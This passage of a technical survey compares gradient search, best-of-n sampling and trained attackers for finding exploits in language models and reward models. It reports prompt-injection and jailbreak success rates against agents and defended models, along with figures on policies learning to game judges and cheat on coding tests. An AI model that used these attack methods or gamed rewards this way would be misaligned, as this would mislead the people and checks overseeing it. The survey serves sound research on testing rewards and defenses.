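where s is 1 if the attack succeeds, u is 1 if the agent also completes the user's task, and q is GPT-4o-mini's probability that the new suffix is better. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the run uses up its budget. Eight failed suffixes can now get eight different rewards, so the policy can learn before its first success.

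AutoInject starts a new training run, limited to 260 queries, for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It changes weights, but it solves one case at a time, as an input search does. The table gives success rates on 80 combinations for two small open models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction alone | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
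| Random mutation, keeping the best suffix | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| TAP (tree search with a language model) | 36.6% | – |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

AutoInject beat evolutionary search on Qwen3-4B by only two combinations out of 80. The GCG and TAP figures come from earlier experiments by Hofer and colleagues, who also reported 44.6% against Qwen3-4B when GPT-5 wrote TAP's attacks. A strong model that hasn't been trained to write attacks can apparently do as well as a weak one that has.

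A test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, supports the same conclusion. On 32 of the hardest combinations, AutoInject succeeded on seven, and no handwritten template succeeded on more than one. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time against the same model, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks, could read the agent's full output and had three times the budget. Its tasks were probably also easier on average.

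### Giving gradient search a different objective

GCG normally searches for a prompt that makes the target begin its reply with a fixed compliant phrase. The target may produce that phrase and then nothing harmful, or it could comply in other words that the search doesn't look for. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that instead maximizes a judge's average score for the target's own responses. It uses the policy gradient to change the prompt while the target's weights stay fixed, so it is still an input search.

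At each step, the search uses up to four responses: the fixed compliant one, a random sample, the target's most likely response and the most likely harmful one found so far. It changes the prompt to favor responses that score above the average of the others.

The new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 defended with circuit breakers. For a text version of PGD, the gains ranged from 5 percentage points on Llama 2 to 30 on the larger of two Gemma models.

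GCG uses its objective first to propose token replacements and then to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues varied the two steps separately. When they used a new objective to choose among random proposals, the attack did much better than ordinary GCG, although gradient-guided proposals did better still. This is consistent with Hofer and colleagues' finding that random proposals did no worse than gradient-guided ones. Much of GCG's weakness therefore seems to come from its objective.

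*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also dropped the fixed phrase and used gradient search to find responses that a safety model rates as unsafe. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 3 after 100 steps, compared with 43% for the best earlier gradient attack.

AutoInject's lead over GCG doesn't show that searching over weights is better than searching over inputs, because AutoInject also had a better objective. AdvPrompter also trained weights, but to elicit a fixed phrase. This difference in objectives mostly disappears when the target is a reward model, because the search can maximize the reward itself. Gradient search may therefore do better against reward models than these jailbreak results suggest.

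### Drawing many samples

The simplest attack makes random changes to the characters of a request and submits different versions until one works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the share S of requests that succeed within n attempts roughly follows

$$-\ln S = a\,n^{-b}$$

and used this formula to forecast results from a tenth as many samples. When S is close to 1, the left side is about equal to the share of requests that still fail. With b = 0.5, cutting that share by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many attempts.

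Progress is slow because some requests are much harder than others. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, only 0.004% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts. Suppose instead that the chance p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. If its density near zero is proportional to p raised to the power b − 1, then for large n

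$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big] \approx C\,n^{-b}$$

where C doesn't depend on n. The easy requests succeed early, and later attempts go mostly to the stubborn ones.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that real success rates don't follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that failures start to fall exponentially at large n, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the tests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once n is large enough for that request to have a good chance of succeeding, the remaining failures disappear quickly.

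The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeating the same prompt n times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. It recommends reporting what share of the n responses are distinct.

### What training adds to a pretrained attacker

Sampling doesn't learn from failed attempts, so training should help most when successes are rare. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested this by switching off parts of AutoInject on 144 combinations from AgentDojo's banking tasks. The frozen versions never updated the policy's weights and kept the best suffix they sampled. The targets were GPT-4.1-nano, which was easy to attack, and GPT-5-nano, which was hard.

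| Attack | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with the same small model | – | 13.9% |
| Random mutation | – | 16.0% |
| Frozen policy | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Frozen policy with comparisons | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Trained policy without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained policy with comparisons (AutoInject) | 97.7% | 36.6% |

Pretrained knowledge and repeated sampling accounted for nearly all the success on the easy target, while training with comparisons doubled the success rate on the hard one. Comparisons alone added 2 points and training alone added 8, but together they added 19, because the comparisons gave the policy a training signal before it had succeeded. This is strong evidence that training can make the search more effective even with only 260 queries, though some of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of what a good attack looks like.

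A second before-and-after test found smaller gains. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to replace a few words in harmful requests, then ran it against three targets with two judges. Training raised the success rate in all six settings, but by about 5 points or less in five of them, which is close to the margin of error. In the sixth, it rose from 38.5% to 58%. PAIR, which has an untrained language model rewrite the whole request, beat the trained attacker in two settings. The attacker had learned from a safety classifier instead of the targets, so this was a fairly weak test of training.

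Suffixes learned in training sometimes work in other cases. Those that AutoInject developed against GPT-5-nano succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with a fixed injected goal, but only 1.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another family of suffixes, which repeat a liturgical word and make little sense, worked on up to 70 of 949 combinations against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the policy copied these from examples in its own prompt, so they are weak evidence that training alone leads to nonsensical suffixes.

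Trained attackers can also fail. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained jailbreak attackers that succeeded nearly 100% of the time against five undefended models. They then trained each model so that its internal activity on a disguised harmful request matched its activity on the plain one. New attackers trained against the defended models almost never succeeded against three of the five.

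All these attackers had help that an ordinary RLHF policy lacks. AutoInject's policy received the attacker's goal and examples, and Nasr and colleagues gave their trained attacker a description of each defense. A policy that learns to answer questions gets no such hints about its reward model's flaws, but it gets many more attempts than AutoInject's 260, so it may still come across exploits.

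## Measuring search and training on one scale

The number of attempts is an imperfect measure for comparing a search with a training run, because some attempts return far more information than others. Each of AutoInject's 260 queries returned a few scores, while a single GCG gradient for a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 128,000 contains 2.56 million numbers.

### Effort and results

A comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) distinguishes an optimizer's power, or how good an outcome it reaches, from its effort, or the resources it uses to reach that outcome. Scorer queries and compute are both measures of effort.

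Queries are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much each one reveals or how many inputs benefit from it. In the gibberish experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored 512 responses per update, eight for each of 64 prompts, and every score helped to adjust the same weights. A search that handles each input separately could use all 512 queries on one prompt. Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity with the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, but the program has to optimize again in every game.

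Compute is a common unit for gradient calculations and score evaluations. The token search by Kwa and colleagues, for example, took about 8 hours on an H100 GPU. But the amount of compute also depends on the size of the scorer and the quality of the code. In a training run, it includes generating the responses, which puts no pressure on the scorer.

The size of the change to an input describes the result of a search rather than how much effort the search took. This measure works well for images, where the attacker starts from a photograph, but a policy writes its whole response, so there is no original to compare it with.

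Yudkowsky proposed a measure that doesn't need one. Take all the possible outcomes, find the share w that are at least as good as the one the optimizer reached, and compute

$$\text{bits of optimization} = \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

A one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20 bits of optimization. The count depends on the probabilities assigned to the possible outcomes, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls a default distribution. A string that is one in a million among random tokens may be far rarer among a language model's responses. When training a policy against a reward model, the natural default is the starting policy.

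Bits also don't measure the size of the improvement or, as commenters on the original post objected, the number of trials. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of a problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to get 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

### Best-of-n in nats

KL divergence is closely related to bits of optimization. Suppose a system draws responses from the starting model until one passes a threshold, and a fraction w of the model's responses would pass. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the system's KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/w). This is Yudkowsky's number in nats instead of bits, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

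For best-of-n sampling, let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score below the chosen one. With one draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the best of n draws, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, this is 11.0 − 1.0, or 10 nats. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws.

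This calculation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were always exact. For the model that answers A or B with equal chance, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, while the true value never passes 0.69.

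The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If δ is at most one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. It is much less accurate for questions with short answers, such as the capital of France, where it was already inaccurate at n = 20. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when every response has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. This requires infinitely many possible responses, which long texts approximate.

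### What a string costs

Input search fits on the same scale. If a policy always writes the string y, only one term of the KL sum remains, and the divergence is

$$1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{p(y)} = -\ln p(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability of y under the starting model.

For 20 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the average negative log-probability under the starting model is at least 20 × ln(128,000), or 235 nats. It would be exactly that if the model gave every string the same probability. Any real model gives some strings more probability than others, which leaves less for a typical random string and raises the average.

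| Selection or behavior | Nats from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 |
| Always giving a response that was one in a thousand | 6.9 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 |
| Always writing one 20-token string with a perplexity of 7 to 159 | 39 to 101 |
| Always writing one string of 20 random tokens | 235 or more, on average |
| Always writing the best string that Kwa and colleagues found | 1,340 |

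The perplexities in the fourth row are for AdvPrompter's suffixes. The string in the last row comes from a gradient search over a context of 133 tokens. Its negative log-probability is about 10 nats per token, close to the 10.4 for a random choice from a vocabulary of 32,000, so by this measure it is about as unnatural as random text.

Best-of-n would need more than 10¹⁰² draws to reach 235 nats. The reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues reached tens of nats, and much of that was probably drift. Readable exploits can require very few nats. Luo and colleagues saw wrong-cube stacking rise from 20% to 69% of attempts, which by itself requires only 0.56 nats, though the whole policy may have moved much further.

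### When one string outweighs every ordinary answer

The optimum under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose that ordinary answers make up nearly all of the starting model's output and all have the same score, while one string of probability p scores Δ points higher. The string outweighs all the ordinary answers together when

$$p \, e^{\Delta/\beta} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta < \frac{\Delta}{-\ln p}$$

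In the gibberish experiment, the trained policy's responses outscored GPT-5's by about 26 points. A 235-nat string with that advantage outweighs ordinary answers only when β is below 26/235, or about 0.11. Its weight changes abruptly around that threshold, from about one hundred-millionth of the weight of ordinary answers at β = 0.12 to about 60 billion times their weight at β = 0.10.

The threshold is easy to misapply because papers define the KL penalty differently. GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues used with the KL penalty turned off, averages the penalty over the tokens of a response. For a 20-token string, this divides the penalty by 20 and raises the threshold to about 2.2.

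The calculation also combines a short string with the score of a long one. The policy in the gibberish experiment could write up to 2,048 tokens, and there is no evidence that 20 tokens could earn the same advantage. 2,048 random tokens would add up to about 24,000 nats, which would put the threshold at about 0.001. But the gibberish was very repetitive, and language models predict repetition well, so a repeated fragment adds far fewer nats after its first few appearances. The right threshold for those responses is probably between 0.001 and 0.11.

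Ordinary answers also vary in score. If their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the optimum also shifts toward the best of them, and the threshold for the 20-token string falls to about 0.086. Mroueh proved that if the starting model's scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a policy K nats away can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. With σ = 1, that is 21.7 points at 235 nats. The string earns 26, so it would be an outlier from that curve. A developer who sampled only ordinary answers couldn't know that such a string existed.

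Having many similar exploits raises the threshold. With M strings of the same probability and score, the condition becomes

$$\beta < \frac{\Delta}{-\ln p - \ln M}$$

If 10 of the 20 tokens could be anything, there would be 128,000¹⁰ such strings. Reaching any of them would take a KL divergence of 118 nats, and the threshold would double to 0.22. The calculation should therefore cover the whole family of exploits. Mądry and colleagues found a huge number of nearly equal exploits around each image. If reward models are similar, the KL divergence needed to reach a single string could greatly overstate how well a KL penalty protects against exploits.

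All this describes the ideal policy. A real training run may never come across the string, however small β is.

### Equal KL, different exploitation

A policy that writes the 20-token gibberish string 4% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average divergence of about 10 nats from its starting model. Best-of-60,000 has about the same divergence, but it would write the string with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁷, because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely.

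A high divergence can also be harmless. If the starting model's ordinary text has a surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, a policy that always gives one particular sensible 500-token answer has a divergence of 250 nats, more than one that always writes the 20 random tokens. The starting model often writes sensible answers, but there are so many that each one is extremely rare.

Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence, training runs with an explicit KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no measurably higher gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. PPO, their training algorithm, also has a built-in limit on how fast the policy changes. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

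In some cases, equal KL does mean equal behavior. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum are identical if the cumulative distribution of the reward is a suitably shifted exponential. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the share of responses scoring below r. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). These factors match for every r only if F is an exponential in r.

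For other rewards, the outputs can differ a lot even when the averages are similar. In an example with three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum could produce very different mixtures of those responses. Yet at equal KL, the two beat the starting model almost equally often.

### How much a score reveals

A yes-or-no score carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits if the policy succeeds 1% of the time. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that for most of training, a reinforcement learning sample carries far less information than a supervised learning sample. A reward model with 1,000 distinguishable scores could supply up to 10 bits, which is still very little for a response hundreds of tokens long.

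Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from an AI company, calculates that a training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each and one bit per response, can absorb at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million responses, could have absorbed at most 5.3 million bits. In support of the argument, Thinking Machines found that training about 3 million parameters added to a model worked as well as training all 8 billion of its original parameters.

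Specifying one string of 20 random tokens takes 235 nats, or 339 bits. A run that supplies 320,000 bits has, in principle, almost a thousand times what it needs to learn that string. Learning a different, unrelated string for each of 10,000 problems would take 3.4 million bits, about ten times what the run supplies. This is a separate reason to expect policy training to find exploits that work on many prompts, although the 320,000 bits are only an upper limit on what training could learn.

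By the same crude count, one GCG gradient with 2.56 million entries could supply more information than the whole mathematics run, even at one bit per entry. But many entries probably carry overlapping information, and random proposals did about as well as gradient-guided ones in tests by Hofer and colleagues. The usable information must therefore be far smaller than the raw count.

Beren Millidge makes the opposite point about scores in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which seems impossible if only the number of bits matters. To explain this, Millidge speculates that nearly all the information in a score concerns the goal, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any one task. Training on scores can therefore quickly reach behavior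 that is a few bits from what the model already does, but not behavior that is very many bits away.

Millidge assumes that the reward is correct. If it isn't, the policy should learn the flaw just as efficiently from the same targeted bits. If the starting model stopped after "Thought Process:" once in a thousand responses, reaching that behavior would take about 10 bits, compared with 339 bits for the random string.

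### Which units to report together

Any comparison of input search with policy training should start with the proxy reward each method reached and a better measure of quality on the same outputs. Without the better measure, a high proxy reward could mean a good answer rather than an exploit.

Researchers should also compute the log-probability of both methods' outputs under the same starting model, in total and per token. The per-token figure distinguishes a long sensible answer, at 0.5 nats per token, from random tokens, at nearly 12. For the policy, they should also report the KL divergence from the starting model over whole responses and the share of responses that are far less probable per token than ordinary text, because a policy with an average KL divergence of 10 nats could still produce gibberish in 4% of its responses.

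Comparisons should report effort separately, including the number of queries, whether each returned a label, a score or a gradient, and the total compute. If a search with access to gradients beats a training run at equal compute, the fair follow-up is to repeat the search using only scores.

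## What it means when no exploit is found

When an optimizer finds no exploit, the scorer may be sound, or the optimizer may have been too weak to find one. For years, people who designed defenses for image classifiers took the failure of weak attacks as evidence that their defenses worked. Their experience shows what to check before trusting a training run that found no exploit.

### Defenses that only broke the attack

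By 2018, most people who proposed a defense tested it with PGD or a similar attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine new defenses whose designers claimed they resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of obfuscation, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

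Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative. In thermometer encoding, a brightness of 0.66 becomes the string 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attackers computed the classifier's output as usual, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. For a preprocessing step g that barely changes the image, they could simply treat g as doing nothing:

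$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The designers of thermometer encoding had reported 50% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut it to zero.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that alter the input or the network at random, so that each gradient is right for only one random draw. One defense randomly resized and padded every picture. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack, and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random transformations t,

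$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

and accuracy fell to zero.

Gradients can vanish or explode, meaning they shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, when a defense runs a network many times in a row, for example to clean up a picture before classifying it. If a function h turns codes z into pictures that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can search over z and skip the repeated runs. This approach showed that Defense-GAN fails in principle. In practice, its imperfect cleaning step disrupted that attack, and another attack succeeded only 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN was the partial break.

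Gradient searches against rewards face similar obstacles. Tokens are discrete, some judges give different answers to the same response from one run to the next, and with image generators the gradient may have to pass back through 50 denoising steps. A failed search may therefore be weak evidence that the reward has no exploit.

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defenses with an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 of the defenses they examined, using known tools and simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Some designers had chosen an objective that even a perfect optimizer could maximize without fooling the classifier. In other cases, a search using only scores worked better than one using the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded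 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own.

Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a more recent case. The designers' own attack on a published defense raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 100% on a sample of images. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Carlini counted over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and said the field had made very limited progress.

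The problem is probably worse for language models, where Nasr and colleagues found that weak or static attacks again made defenses look robust. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that success is harder to define, that searching over text is close to random search, and that human experts often find better attacks than any optimizer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defenses for earlier models, but expects fewer such checks now because attacks on language models require far more resources.

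One of these difficulties doesn't arise with reward models, because they already output a number to maximize. It can still be hard to decide whether a high-scoring response is bad.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Each has a rough equivalent in reward training.

| Attack on an image classifier | Optimization against a reward |
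|---|---|
| An attack without the gradient beats one that uses it | A policy trained on scores finds exploits after a gradient search has failed |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses | Best-of-n sampling reaches a higher reward than the trained policy |
| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | A search over whole responses ends below the score of a known good answer |
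| A much larger limit barely helps | A much weaker KL penalty barely raises the reward |
| One large step beats many small ones | The reward peaks early in the run, then falls |

The third row needs some explanation. An attacker who can change pixels without limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so anything short of 100% success means the attack is faulty. A reward model isn't guaranteed to have an exploit, since a perfect one would have none. But a search over whole responses could return the best known answer, so the search has failed if its result scores lower than that answer.

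Qwen's process reward model is a good example of the first sign. After their token search failed, Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the model resisted optimization entirely, but training a policy on its scores soon reached the maximum reward. The search had run for only 1,000 rounds with one random seed. A test that took much less compute showed that the score depended little on whether a solution answered the question, since deleting the question lowered the average score by only 0.07.

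*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows several of the signs at once. It describes image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess at the label. One such network was 88.5% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.7% for the same network trained in the usual way. After 250 steps of PGD, the network trained by reinforcement learning was still 56% accurate, and the other only 5%.

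That looks like a big gain in robustness, but other results in the paper contradict it:

- Adversarial images made for the ordinary classifier, within the same limit, cut the accuracy of the reinforcement-trained one to 8%.
- Raising the limit on the length of the change from 0.5 to 7 lowered its accuracy only from 71% to 56%. At a length of 7, the typical color value can move by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should be plenty.
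- Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes the random Square Attack, the two classifiers ended up almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.6%.

Zou and colleagues rightly conclude that reinforcement learning made adversarial examples harder to find with the gradient but didn't remove them. During the attack, the reinforcement-learned classifier's gradients were about a sixth as long as the ordinary classifier's, and successive gradients tended to point in somewhat opposite directions. Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training did give real protection, with 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone.

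The paper's experiments test attacks on classifiers produced by reinforcement learning. They don't test how well reinforcement learning exploits a scorer, so they aren't evidence that it is bad at finding exploits, though the title is easy to misread that way.

### How much a clean run rules out

A training run can also stay clean because the policy never tried the exploit. If an exploit appears with probability p in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once in N responses is

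$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

Suppose the probability p that a response contains the exploit is one in a million, and each training step scores 512 responses. A run of 200 steps scores 102,400 responses and has about a 10% chance of producing the exploit. A run of 2,000 steps has about a 64% chance, and reaching 95% would take nearly 6,000 steps. If N responses contain no exploit, we can be 95% confident only that exploits occur less often than about 3/N. For the 200-step run, that limit is about one response in 34,000.

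A single reward for an exploit is usually not enough for the policy to adopt it. In the *Which Loopholes Get Found?* runs, a policy received between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before the exploit clearly began to spread.

These calculations assume that p stays the same, but training changes the policy. Suppose p starts at one in a million and doubles after every 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the exploit should appear about 105 times, so the policy would almost certainly find it. If p instead halves after every 200 steps, the chance of ever seeing the exploit falls from 64% to about 19%. Rewards for partial exploits can raise p by pulling the policy toward the full exploit, but p may fall if the policy settles on one style of answer and stops producing odd responses.

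For a known exploit, developers can measure p directly at each checkpoint instead of waiting for the exploit to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates to the far larger number of queries a deployed model receives. Direct measurement doesn't help with exploits that nobody has thought of.

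*Which Loopholes Get Found?* directly tests how misleading a clean run can be. Three runs against a very vulnerable judge showed no exploitation for 300 steps. The researchers then repeated the runs after fine-tuning the policy on data in which exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the answers. All three new runs exploited the same judge, so the clean runs reflected what the starting policy tended to write. A quarter is a large share, but 3% to 3.8% was enough in six other runs.

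Prompt difficulty also mattered. Among runs whose starting policy had seen exploit strings, 12 of 21 exploited the reward on hard problems and none did on easy ones. Most answers to easy problems already earn the reward, so an exploit adds little. A developer who tests a reward on easy prompts could therefore find no exploit even when the judge is badly flawed.

Repeated runs also differ a lot. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and noted the point at which at least half of a policy's responses were cheating. Even with identical settings, the median of five runs differed from the median of another five by 24% on average. Sampling more responses per prompt or putting easy problems first could make a policy reach that point sooner.

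Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that cheats more at the start doesn't always reach that point sooner. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, however, how often the starting policy was rewarded for an exploit predicted the timing well. This may be because the runs in that paper shared one training recipe, while Deng and colleagues varied the recipe. A developer who measures starting rates still has to run the tests with the recipe they plan to use.

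### Testing a reward before trusting it

These results suggest a procedure for testing a reward:

1. Choose a held-out measure of quality that training never uses, such as a program that checks final answers or people who read a random sample of responses. It should have as little as possible in common with the reward model, because two models built from the same base may share their flaws.
2. Check that the test can find an exploit at all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer outside the required box, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150. If a run can't find a planted flaw of this kind, its failure to find a natural one means little.
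3. Search over inputs. Let the search write the whole response, and try gradients, random changes and a language model's suggestions. For each exploit found, measure how often the starting policy already produces it.
4. Train for several times as long as the planned run, with at least five random seeds and plenty of hard prompts.
5. Repeat the training with a weak KL penalty, then with none. If the reward still doesn't rise, suspect the optimizer before crediting the reward model.
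6. Repeat it with a stronger policy and with one from another model family. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's rate of cheating on a separate coding test from 3% to 17%, and rates varied widely between models given the same training. It also helps to train a policy specifically to fool the reward model, as Bukharin and colleagues did.

After any repair, the developer should start a new search with new seeds, because both KataGo and the image defenses looked safe against the attacks their developers had already seen.

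The second step is probably the most neglected, and it takes few resources compared with the others. Without it, nobody can tell whether the test found no exploit because the reward is robust or because the test was weak.

### When limited robustness is enough

Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a reward model has no exploits, but such proof may not be necessary. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker's computing power in a test is meaningless, since a defense that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness. That is right for security, where the attacker chooses how long to search, but in training the developer makes that choice. If ten times the planned amount of training finds no exploit, the planned run may well be safe, even if a gradient search could find nonsense with an enormous score. Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to choose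 problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

The strength of this argument depends on drift. Suppose five test runs of 2,000 steps, with 512 responses per step, all stay clean. If every response has the same chance p of being an exploit, that is 5.12 million responses without one, and we can be 95% confident that a planned run of 200 steps has at most about a 6% chance of producing any. But if exploits emerge through drift, the responses within a run are not independent, and the test amounts to five trials. At the same confidence level, the chance that another run of that length produces an exploit could then be as high as 45%. The planned run is shorter, so its risk should be lower, but the test doesn't show by how much.

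The argument also covers only the training that the developer tested. A stronger policy, more responses per prompt or a different order of problems can make exploits appear earlier, and developers regularly change all of these when they scale up. The argument depends, too, on the held-out measure detecting any exploit, including persuasive wrong answers.
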